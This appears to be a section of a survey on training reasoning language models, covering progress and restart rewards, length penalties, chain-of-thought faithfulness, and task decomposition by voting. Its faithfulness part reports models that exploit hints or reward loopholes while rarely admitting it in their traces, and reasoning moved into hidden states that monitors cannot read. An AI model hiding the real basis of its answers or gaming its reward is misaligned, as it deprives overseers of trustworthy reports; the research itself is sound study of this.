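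An outcome reward doesn't measure whether each extra attempt was useful. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the task as meta-learning, or learning how to learn. A model should use its earlier attempts at an unfamiliar problem to improve later ones, and training should reward it for doing so.

They split a trace into episodes z₀, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁, such as separate attempts. Let J(z₀, …, zⱼ) be the chance of a right answer if the model had to stop thinking after episode j and answer at once, and let J\*ⱼ be the best chance any fine-tuned version of the model could achieve with that budget. The cumulative regret is the expected total shortfall:

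regret = average of Σⱼ [J\*ⱼ − J(z₀, …, zⱼ)]

Here are two invented traces that both end in the right answer.

| Chance of a right answer if stopped after | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Episode 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Episode 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Episode 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the best possible chance were 0.9 throughout, trace A would have a regret of 1.1 and trace B 2.1. An outcome reward scores them equally.

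Nobody knows J\*, so Qu and colleagues reward progress instead. With r for the outcome reward and α for the strength of the bonus, the objective is

average of r + α · average of Σⱼ [J(after episode j) − J(before episode j)]

Like the progress credits in the previous section, these bonuses would add up to the same total for traces A and B. The objective avoids this by judging each new episode from a starting point that an earlier version of the policy wrote. Episodes 2 and 3 of trace B then earn no bonus, and neither does the redundant last episode of trace A. One weakness is that an episode may look useless when it ends but prepare for a later success.

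The reinforcement learning version of the method cuts a trace after a random number of episodes, then samples some outputs that answer immediately and some that continue thinking. It compares their rewards within one group, so training favors further thinking only when it earns more reward than answering immediately.

Qu and colleagues found evidence that current training doesn't already do this by cutting off traces from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On problems where the model wrote 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose with each one. On problems where it wrote 41 to 45, accuracy stayed flat or sometimes fell with more episodes. Stopping early and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers did better than letting the trace continue. The problems with long traces are probably harder, but that doesn't explain why voting after a shorter trace would be more accurate.

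They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Further training | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 55.0 | 46.0 |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 50.8 | Not tested |
| Outcome reward with progress bonus | 55.9 | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues accurately describe the gain as two to three times that of GRPO, but this amounts to only about one extra percentage point. Both models had already learned to write long traces, so there may have been little left to gain. Token efficiency improved more substantially, to about 1.5 times GRPO's.

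### Search order, restarts and strategies

The finer rewards in the previous section mostly raised accuracy, but in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026), the plain reward for a correct result generally did best. Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters were given a set of facts and rules in plain English and asked for a proof. A proof counted as correct only if every step it needed was valid. The models first learned to imitate written-out searches and then trained with GRPO. The plain reward was 1 for any correct proof. The others shrank as the search became less efficient, so a correct proof that took twice as much search as A\* received half the reward.

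On the ProofWriter dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from about 0% to as much as 93.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given examples only in its prompt, scored 79.6%. The efficiency rewards shortened searches but reduced accuracy somewhat.

It also mattered which searches the models imitated. A\* needs an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and Opedal and colleagues could supply the exact figure. On a dataset with longer proofs, models that imitated searches guided by the exact figure found efficient proofs but solved relatively few problems, while models that imitated a search with no estimate solved the most. Opedal and colleagues suggest that the exact estimate is hard to learn when there are many possibilities. A perfectly guided search has much the same drawback as a clean solution, since the model is trained on good choices without the information that produced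 them.

A model can also abandon an attempt altogether. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, took wrong answers from two models, cut them short and had the models continue from there. In most cases, the chance of success had already dropped considerably after the first 20% of the text. Their method therefore allows three endings. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a decision to restart earns the estimated chance of succeeding from scratch:

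P(right) · (1 − P(restart)ᴿ) / (1 − P(restart))

R is the maximum number of rounds, set to 5 in training. If other samples for the question are right 40% of the time and restart 30% of the time, restarting has an expected reward of 0.57. Restarting is then the better choice whenever the current attempt has less than a 57% chance of success.

Restarts rose from 0.5% of outputs to over 30%. Across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO. But this comparison let the Re² models restart until they gave an answer, which takes more tokens. When Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of samples and took a majority vote, restarting was consistently better only above 64 samples and could be worse with few. Neither method learned to solve questions that the base model never solved. On those questions the Re² model nearly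 always restarted, so someone still has to decide when it should give up.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, separate choosing a method from doing the arithmetic. A teacher model describes how to solve each problem using variable names and no numbers, and the student model learns to imitate these descriptions. This puts the strategies in the student's weights, whereas some other systems store them as code outside the model. Reinforcement learning then trains the student to apply the strategies, with an added reward for being confident when right and unsure when wrong.

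| Method | Average on GSM8K and SVAMP, four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 87.9 |
| Fine-tuning on full traces | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning on strategies | 87.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 88.6 |
| Strategies, then reinforcement learning with the confidence reward | 90.7 |

Training on strategies worked better than training on full traces, but on its own it didn't beat a good prompt. Part of the final lead comes from the confidence reward, without which average scores on a wider set of six tests fell by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The word problems in these tests rarely have several plausible approaches, so the results provide little evidence about choosing between strategies.

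### What makes traces longer

Longer traces often accompany better results during training, but when Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from two models, the longer answers to the same problem were less often right. An early mistake can explain both the length and the failure, and cutting the answer short wouldn't repair it. More tokens help when the model uses them to find an error or try something better, but not when it uses them to elaborate on a bad start.

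Some of the length comes from the algorithm. GRPO's formula, as Wang and Zhang write it, divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, a wrong output had an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.0058 per token over 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 over 1,000. The formula therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while favouring short answers among the right ones. On hard questions, where most outputs are wrong, this can lengthen traces without improving them. Dividing every output by the same constant would remove the effect.

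A low token limit cuts off unfinished answers, as described earlier, and leaves little room for second attempts, but a high limit does not discourage long answers to easy questions. The resulting waste of tokens is often called overthinking. In the talk *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models*, Lambert (2025) mentions models that used hundreds of tokens or even a thousand on 2 + 3.

A flat penalty on length, the obvious remedy, can train a model to guess. Suppose every 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.1. On a hard question, careful work takes 6,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. An immediate guess that is right 5% of the time averages about 0.05, so training favours guessing. If the penalty applies only to right answers, careful work averages 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16, and training favours it instead. In the test by Qu and colleagues,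 a length penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average and by 6.4 points on AIME 2025. The test covered one kind of penalty on one small model, so better designs may lose less accuracy.

A better rule would be to continue only while the expected rise in the chance of success is worth the extra tokens. To follow it, a model has to judge how hard the question is and how well its current attempt is going. The progress bonus and the restart reward both train this judgement indirectly, and the Re² model did restart less often on easier questions. Both methods estimate the chance of success by sampling many outputs during training, which would take extra compute when answering a user's question.

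### Parts of reasoning without their own reward

Lambert divides what an independent reasoning model needs into four traits. The last column compares them with the training methods above.

| Trait | What it means | Available training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Solving self-contained problems | The checker's verdict on the answer |
| Calibration | Matching effort to difficulty | Indirect, through length penalties, progress bonuses and restarts |
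| Strategy | Choosing a promising approach and seeing alternatives | Partial, through imitation and rewards for abandoning a bad attempt |
| Abstraction | Breaking a task into parts the model can handle, perhaps with tools or other models | No direct reward |

When Lambert gave DeepSeek-R1-0528 a very hard mathematics problem, it immediately began constructing a polynomial without comparing approaches. This is one anecdote, but an outcome reward does little to reinforce planning directly. If an arithmetic slip ruins a good plan, the plan receives the same negative advantage as the slip.

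Lambert suggests starting with plans written by experts, which a model could learn from by supervised fine-tuning. An expert can write a plan of five to ten steps much more easily than a convincing 10,000-token trace. Reinforcement learning on larger tasks might then make the model more likely to write plans that work. But a model can learn to write plausible plans without learning which ones succeed. Scoring a plan fairly would mean carrying it out several times, so comparing eight plans with eight attempts each would take 64 full attempts at one task.

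Training on small problems may even make models plan less. When Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but made subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. That may be efficient in Countdown, where there are only a few numbers to combine and a wrong guess wastes one line. On a task that takes hours, dividing the work badly wastes far more, and trying every alternative is impractical.

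## Whether the written reasoning does the work

A reasoning trace can look sensible and have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers who identify habits such as checking and backtracking by reading traces are therefore assuming that the text reflects what the model is doing.

### Four properties of a trace

It helps to separate four properties that a trace may have:

- Valid: each step follows from what came before.
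- Useful: removing the trace lowers accuracy.
- Used as it reads: changing a step changes the answer in the way the text implies.
- Complete: the trace mentions whatever decided the answer.

A trace can be valid even when the model doesn't need it to reach the answer. For example, a model that has memorised the sum of the primes below 20 may list all eight and add them correctly, but it would have answered 77 without writing out the steps.

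A trace can also be useful even if the model doesn't follow the reasoning written in it. Suppose a model gets the sum right only after writing a page of text, because the extra tokens let the network do more computation. If someone changes an 11 to a 12 on that page and the answer is still 77, the written addition probably didn't produce it.

Finally, a model can base its answer on a trace that omits something that influenced the reasoning. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. The model writes an argument for C, and would choose a different option if the argument supported that one instead. But it argued for C because of the professor's preference, which the trace leaves out.

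Researchers use "faithful" to mean either that the model uses the reasoning in a trace as written or that the trace includes all the reasoning behind the answer. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether traces are faithful without disagreeing about any facts.

### How training can preserve useless text

An outcome reward reinforces whatever tends to accompany accepted answers, so it should reinforce useful traces on average. It doesn't guarantee the other three properties.

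Suppose a model has to approve or deny loan applications, and the checker secretly rewards approving Canadians and denying Americans. The base model doesn't know this, so it writes about income and debts. For one Canadian applicant, three of eight outputs approve the loan, each after a paragraph praising the applicant's income. GRPO gives these three an advantage of +1.29 and the five denials −0.77. The update makes approval more likely, along with every token of the three paragraphs about income.

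After many updates, the network may approve Canadians without writing anything about nationality. All eight outputs are then correct, so every advantage is zero and training does not remove the paragraph about income. This leftover text is called vestigial reasoning.

Some early traces may mention nationality and approve the loan for that reason. These traces succeed more often than the others, so training makes them more common. But once the network can apply the rule without writing it down, mentioning it no longer helps. The share of traces that give the real reason may therefore rise at first and then stall. If the secret rule instead approved only applicants with negative income, mentioning income could even hurt, because the model would usually then argue for the wrong decision.

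This account may exaggerate how much of a trace is useless. Any penalty on length should gradually remove text that doesn't help, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes long traces, was trained without one. Some of the known examples come from unusual conditions, such as training that scored the trace as well as the answer. But a length penalty wouldn't necessarily leave an informative trace, because the network can reach the loan decision without writing anything, which makes the shortest successful trace an empty one.

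### Measuring whether training makes traces matter

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces short to see how much they mattered. Their measure of causal importance is

CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score near 0 means the trace hardly affected the answer.

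A second measure, sufficiency, concerns what a reader can learn from the trace. Software removes the answer from the trace, and another model then tries to work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The trace is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. They then trained the same model to answer without a reasoning trace. On puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either score was high, the version trained with traces was 18 points more accurate. So the model learned to depend on its trace for some puzzles, but for others it kept writing traces that didn't improve accuracy.

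Familiar questions may have a similar effect. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on questions that a model had already met in earlier training. Afterwards, in about half of the cases, the model seemed to start from a remembered answer and write the trace to fit it. This is an inference from statistical patterns, which is less direct than cutting the trace. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes related work in which models relied more on their traces when problems needed more computation, and also when the models had been trained to reason. Larger models without such training often bypassed their traces.

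### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on deliberately irrelevant traces. They used mazes because a program could check every step. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a solution and a record of the A\* search for it. For a second group of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

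A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved 10.0% of new ones. The table shows results for models trained with traces and tested on the same type of maze. "Valid" is the share of right answers whose whole trace was a correct A\* search.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Solved before GRPO (%) | Solved after GRPO (%) | Valid before (%) | Valid after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
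| No loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Loops allowed | Correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Loops allowed | Swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

Training on traces about the wrong maze therefore worked as well as training on correct ones, and often better. On mazes with loops, GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces by 33 points, while its share of valid traces nearly halved. The validity test is strict, since a single illegal step invalidates the whole trace, but that doesn't explain why training on irrelevant traces worked so well.

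Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces need to be consistent rather than correct. On a smaller dataset, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it. Another possible explanation is that the extra tokens let the network do more computation. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can learn to use meaningless filler tokens this way. Wei and colleagues had found that dots helped little when models were only prompted to produce them.

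A trace that compares candidate chess moves may be more closely tied to the answer than a search log. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models of 20 and 50 million parameters, and reinforcement learning improved the moves that their traces considered, including the opponent's likely replies. The models also became more likely to play the best move they had considered, though they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Both experiments used very small models, so neither shows what happens in a large model trained on ordinary text.

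### Changing steps and erasing facts

Experimenters usually test whether a model uses the reasoning in a trace by corrupting a step and checking whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found a flaw in this test. Worked solutions to GSM8K problems usually end with a line that states the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of such solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which shows that the model had mostly been copying the stated answer.

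Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line. Models of 3 to 7 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, but a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%. When models wrote their own solutions instead of reading finished ones, they settled on an answer early in less than 5% of cases.

A model may also repair a corrupted step from what it already knows. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore removed the knowledge from the weights:

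1. The model writes a trace and an answer.
2. A short round of training makes the content of one step less probable.
3. The altered model answers the question again, without a trace.
4. The experimenters repeat this for each step, starting from the original model, and count the trace as faithful if erasing any single step changes the answer.

In tests of four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets, erasing a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, erasing a step changed the answer more often than having another model add a mistake to the text.

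Erasing a step also changed up to about 5% of answers to unrelated questions. The traces had about five steps each, so if every erasure changed 3% of answers as a side effect, about 14% of traces would pass by chance. These chance passes account for only part of the result. But the method applies only to questions the model answers the same way with and without a trace, so it can show that the trace and the direct answer draw on the same knowledge, but not that the model needed to write the trace.

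Tutek and colleagues also asked people how well each step supported the answer. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effects of erasing the steps.

### Hints that models don't mention

Hint experiments test whether traces are complete. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

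Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential version of this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning with an outcome reward raised this share at first, but it soon plateaued, as in the loan example. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

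Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models of 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and 69.7% of the traces for those answers contained an acknowledgment of the hint. This share ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied by hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged in the trace (%) |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
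| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, but this doesn't show that it had become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria were broader, and the model may have changed. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge, as Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one judging method and 98.9% with another. Model size explained little, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

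Readers who see only the final answer miss much of this information. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the same models' outputs for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of cases where a model followed the hint, such words appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The search is crude because words like "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons.

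An agent also picks up information from emails, documents and tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted a user's preferences, such as political views, in either the user's message or a tool's output. They tested 15 open models of 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters and counted how often the models stated in their traces that they had decided to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether they mentioned the preference. Among answers that matched the preference, every model stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Incomplete traces could therefore be a particular problem when one model call acts on text that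 another has returned.

The rest of a trace can still matter when it doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applied the unlearning test to traces that had failed a hint test, and argues that such traces can still be faithful. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint might work, such as leading to an obviously illogical argument or slightly biasing many sentences in turn. Restarting the model from different points in the trace can help distinguish them.

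Some of a hint's influence seems to be present before the model writes anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes, or simple classifiers, on a model's internal activity. Probes applied before the trace began predicted hint use as well as a language model did after reading the whole trace.

### Reasoning in hidden states

If the wording of a trace matters so little in some tasks, a model might not need words. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens as a store that carries information from one step of the computation to the next, regardless of their meaning in English. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from traces had little effect on accuracy. Replacing each written number with a single special token helped with multiplying two five-digit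 numbers but did worse on problems where the tokens had to store larger numbers.

Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, goes further by feeding the model's hidden state, a list of often thousands of numbers, directly back in as the next input. An ordinary model first converts the hidden state into one token and reads that token back in, which passes on at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Coconut's training starts from worked solutions in words and gradually replaces the written steps with hidden ones, while the model still learns to predict the remaining text and the answer. The hidden steps involve no random choice of token, so gradients can pass through them. But this also means that GRPO has no probability to raise or lower for a hidden step, unless developers add some randomness.

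Looped models run the same layers several times before producing each token, which adds computation without adding parameters or lengthening the written reasoning. Developers can train them on ordinary text from the start. Several groups developed these models further in 2025 and 2026.

In both designs, more of the reasoning happens in steps people can't read. A grader can't score these steps as text, and researchers running a hint experiment can't check whether the steps mention the hint. They can still use probes or alter the hidden states directly. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) replaced the hidden reasoning states of a chess model with a fixed vector or random noise, which hardly changed how often the model made legal moves, before or after reinforcement learning. Hidden reasoning, like written reasoning, can evidently have little effect on what a model does, though making a legal move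 is much easier than finding a good one.

### Rewarding readable traces

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are less informative to monitors than those of its predecessors. Researchers disagree about whether training should reward readable traces.

The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* argues, in discussing R1-Zero's mixture of languages, that a reward for right answers gives a model no reason to make its reasoning readable to others. It proposes rewarding models for persuading a varied group of other models, on the assumption that right answers are easier to argue for.

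Yu and colleagues provide some experimental support. When they added either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, both measures generally improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, but the gains remained when they removed restatements of the question before scoring. On eight kinds of puzzle with very low scores, fine-tuning on 64 example traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before RLVR raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4, and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65.

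The opposing argument is that such rewards may improve only the appearance of reasoning. The judges described earlier accepted most solutions with an altered number, and people's ratings barely matched the steps that mattered in the unlearning test. Training on either kind of judgement could therefore favour convincing text over the steps the model relies on. If a grader marks down any trace that mentions a leaked answer, training will make such mentions rarer even if the model still uses the answer. A model can also raise its causal importance score by answering worse whenever the trace stops early.

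Developers can also leave the trace alone and give users a separate summary, as OpenAI did with o1. This makes the output easier to read without putting training pressure on the trace, but the summary will be incomplete if the trace is.

A fairer way to test the disagreement would be to train a model for one property and measure the others. For example, a developer could train for sufficiency and then check whether the model mentions hints more often. Yu and colleagues tested their rewards only with their own two measures and a check of writing quality, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

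## Splitting a task by a plan fixed in advance

When developers split a task among several model calls, anything a later call needs has to be in the text it receives. Developers usually accept this restriction because mistakes add up over a long task.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is pⁿ. At p = 0.99, this is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

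Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find H, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with per-step accuracy p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing a task of about H = 69 steps. At p = 0.999, H rises to about 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

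The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never repairs a mistake. Ignoring repairs makes long tasks look harder than they are. If a model with p = 0.99 catches nine in ten of its errors before they matter, its effective p rises to 0.999, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%.

But p can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total, so there was nothing to plan. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing a trace. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

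Longer inputs explain part of this decline, but so do the models' own mistakes, since planting wrong totals in the history made later turns less accurate. Larger models were no more resistant to earlier mistakes, but models trained to write long traces were unaffected by them. These models also completed far more steps in a single response, with GPT-5 carrying out over 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 carrying out 432. These figures date from September 2025, so they don't show the limits of current models.

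### The dispute over Towers of Hanoi

In Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 1,048,575 for 20.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that write long traces, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this puzzle and three others. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. On Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models started to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain complexity.

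*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for only 12 or 13 disks, and models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, the larger cases had no solution because the boat was too small, but models still scored zero on them. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

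Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. They note that models mostly failed with three or more pairs of people, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. The output limit is a weaker explanation for the failures on Hanoi. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and a model that stops early leaves its list of moves unfinished instead of making an illegal move. The programs show that models know the procedure, but carrying it out move by move is a different ability.

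Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit on Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Shorter outputs were not enough to make the model reliable, and it still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable River Crossing cases, however, the model managed up to 100 pairs.

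### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the puzzle as finely as possible and added a way to correct errors. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Put the procedure in every prompt. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it in place.
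2. Ask a fresh model call for one move. The call receives the procedure, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position.
3. Discard any output that is longer than 750 tokens or malformed, for example because a disk is missing from the position.
4. Collect more outputs until one answer leads every other by k votes. Two answers match only if both the move and the position are identical.
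5. Give the winning move and position to the next call.

With k = 3, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without error. That took at least 3.1 million calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI did not design to write long reasoning traces.

MAKER involved no training. People supplied the procedure, the size of each step and the format of the position, so MAKER is a fixed script in the sense used earlier. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle, and say they chose the puzzle to test execution.

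### The mathematics of the vote

In the worst case for voting, every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. Each vote is right with probability p.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It has w wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. If every vote is reversed, the wrong answer wins, and the probability becomes pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The right answer's overall odds of winning are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which gives

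P(wrong answer wins) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of an error on each move is about one in 970,000. The 20-disk puzzle takes slightly more than 970,000 moves, so the chance of finishing without an error is about 34%. With k = 4, the chance of an error on each move falls to one in 96 million, and the chance of finishing without an error rises to 99%.

The next table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle at other accuracies.

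| Accuracy of one vote | Smallest k for at least 95% success | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 |

The required k grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. At p = 0.99, a task of 100 million moves would need k = 5. But when p is below 0.5, a larger k makes errors more likely. At p = 0.4, the error rate rises from 60% with one vote to 77% with k = 3.

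Voting costs less when each call handles a small step. If each call made 1,000 moves at p = 0.99, two outputs would rarely agree on all of them. By Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, the whole task would then cost about 17,000 times as much as with one move per call.

They used the same mathematics to choose a model. The expected cost is roughly

c · s · k / (v(2p − 1))

where c is the price of one call, s is the number of moves and v is the share of outputs that pass the checks in point 3. They estimated p from a sample of moves. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token, but GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest proprietary model for the whole task, by thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less reliable.

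They calculated that k = 3 was enough for their target of 95% success. By the formula, this means an error rate of at most 0.36% per vote. They report error rates on the order of 1 in 1,000 for outputs of up to about 700 tokens, and about 1 in 10 for longer ones.

### Can splitting replace a better model?

Meyerson and colleagues present extreme decomposition as an alternative to building ever more capable models. The argument has five premises:

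1. The steps are known in advance.
2. Each step is small enough that the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.
3. The state after each step can be written down in full, so the next call needs nothing else.
4. Errors are independent, so they don't keep recurring at the same step.
5. Software can tell whether two answers agree.

If all five premises hold, extra votes can make an ordinary model as reliable as needed, with compute that grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. Here is how well the premises hold for Hanoi, fixing a bug in a program and proving a theorem.

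| Premise | Towers of Hanoi | Software repair | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known steps | Yes | Only in outline, such as "find the cause" | Rarely, since finding them is most of the work |
| Small steps | Yes | Some edits, but often not the diagnosis | Routine algebra, but not the key idea |
| Full state | Three lists of disks | Code and test results, but perhaps not what users intended | Yes, in a formal language such as Lean |
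| Independent errors | Nearly | Unlikely if the fault report is misleading | Unlikely if a false lemma looks plausible |
| Comparable answers | Exact match | Two good repairs may share no code | Two good next steps may differ |

Suppose an invoicing program sometimes charges tax twice. One call could reproduce the bug, another could find its cause, and a third could write the fix. But nobody can specify the third call's input until the second has found the cause, and most votes may go to the obvious cause even if it's wrong. Voting on fixes is also difficult. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples raised accuracy on short Python problems by only 2 points, because correct programs can be written in many ways.

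Running a test suite on each repair removes the need to compare repairs or find a majority, because one passing repair is enough. As in training, the quality of the tests limits the quality of the result.

A proof checker does the same for a formal proof, but a valid step may still not help complete the proof. The solution to the windmill problem described earlier depends on an unusual opening construction, which a majority vote will discard if only a few samples propose it. The argument therefore works for carrying out a known procedure, but much less well for tasks that require finding one.

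Meyerson and colleagues also claim that a call with a narrow task and little context is safer because it is easier to audit and contain, but they didn't test this. A model that sees only a small part of a task could also fail to recognize that the whole task is harmful.

### Steps that defeat the vote

The fourth premise came close to failing even on Hanoi. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, while almost all the others took three or a few more. In the sample outputs for both wrong answers, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. Both answers contained the same illegal move but different versions of the new position, which split the wrong votes between them.

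Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random moves twice each and found none that was wrong both times. This is reassuring about typical moves, but the sample had only a 1% chance of including any particular move. If the model favoured a wrong answer on one move in 100,000, the puzzle would contain about ten such moves, and raising k would make failure more certain.

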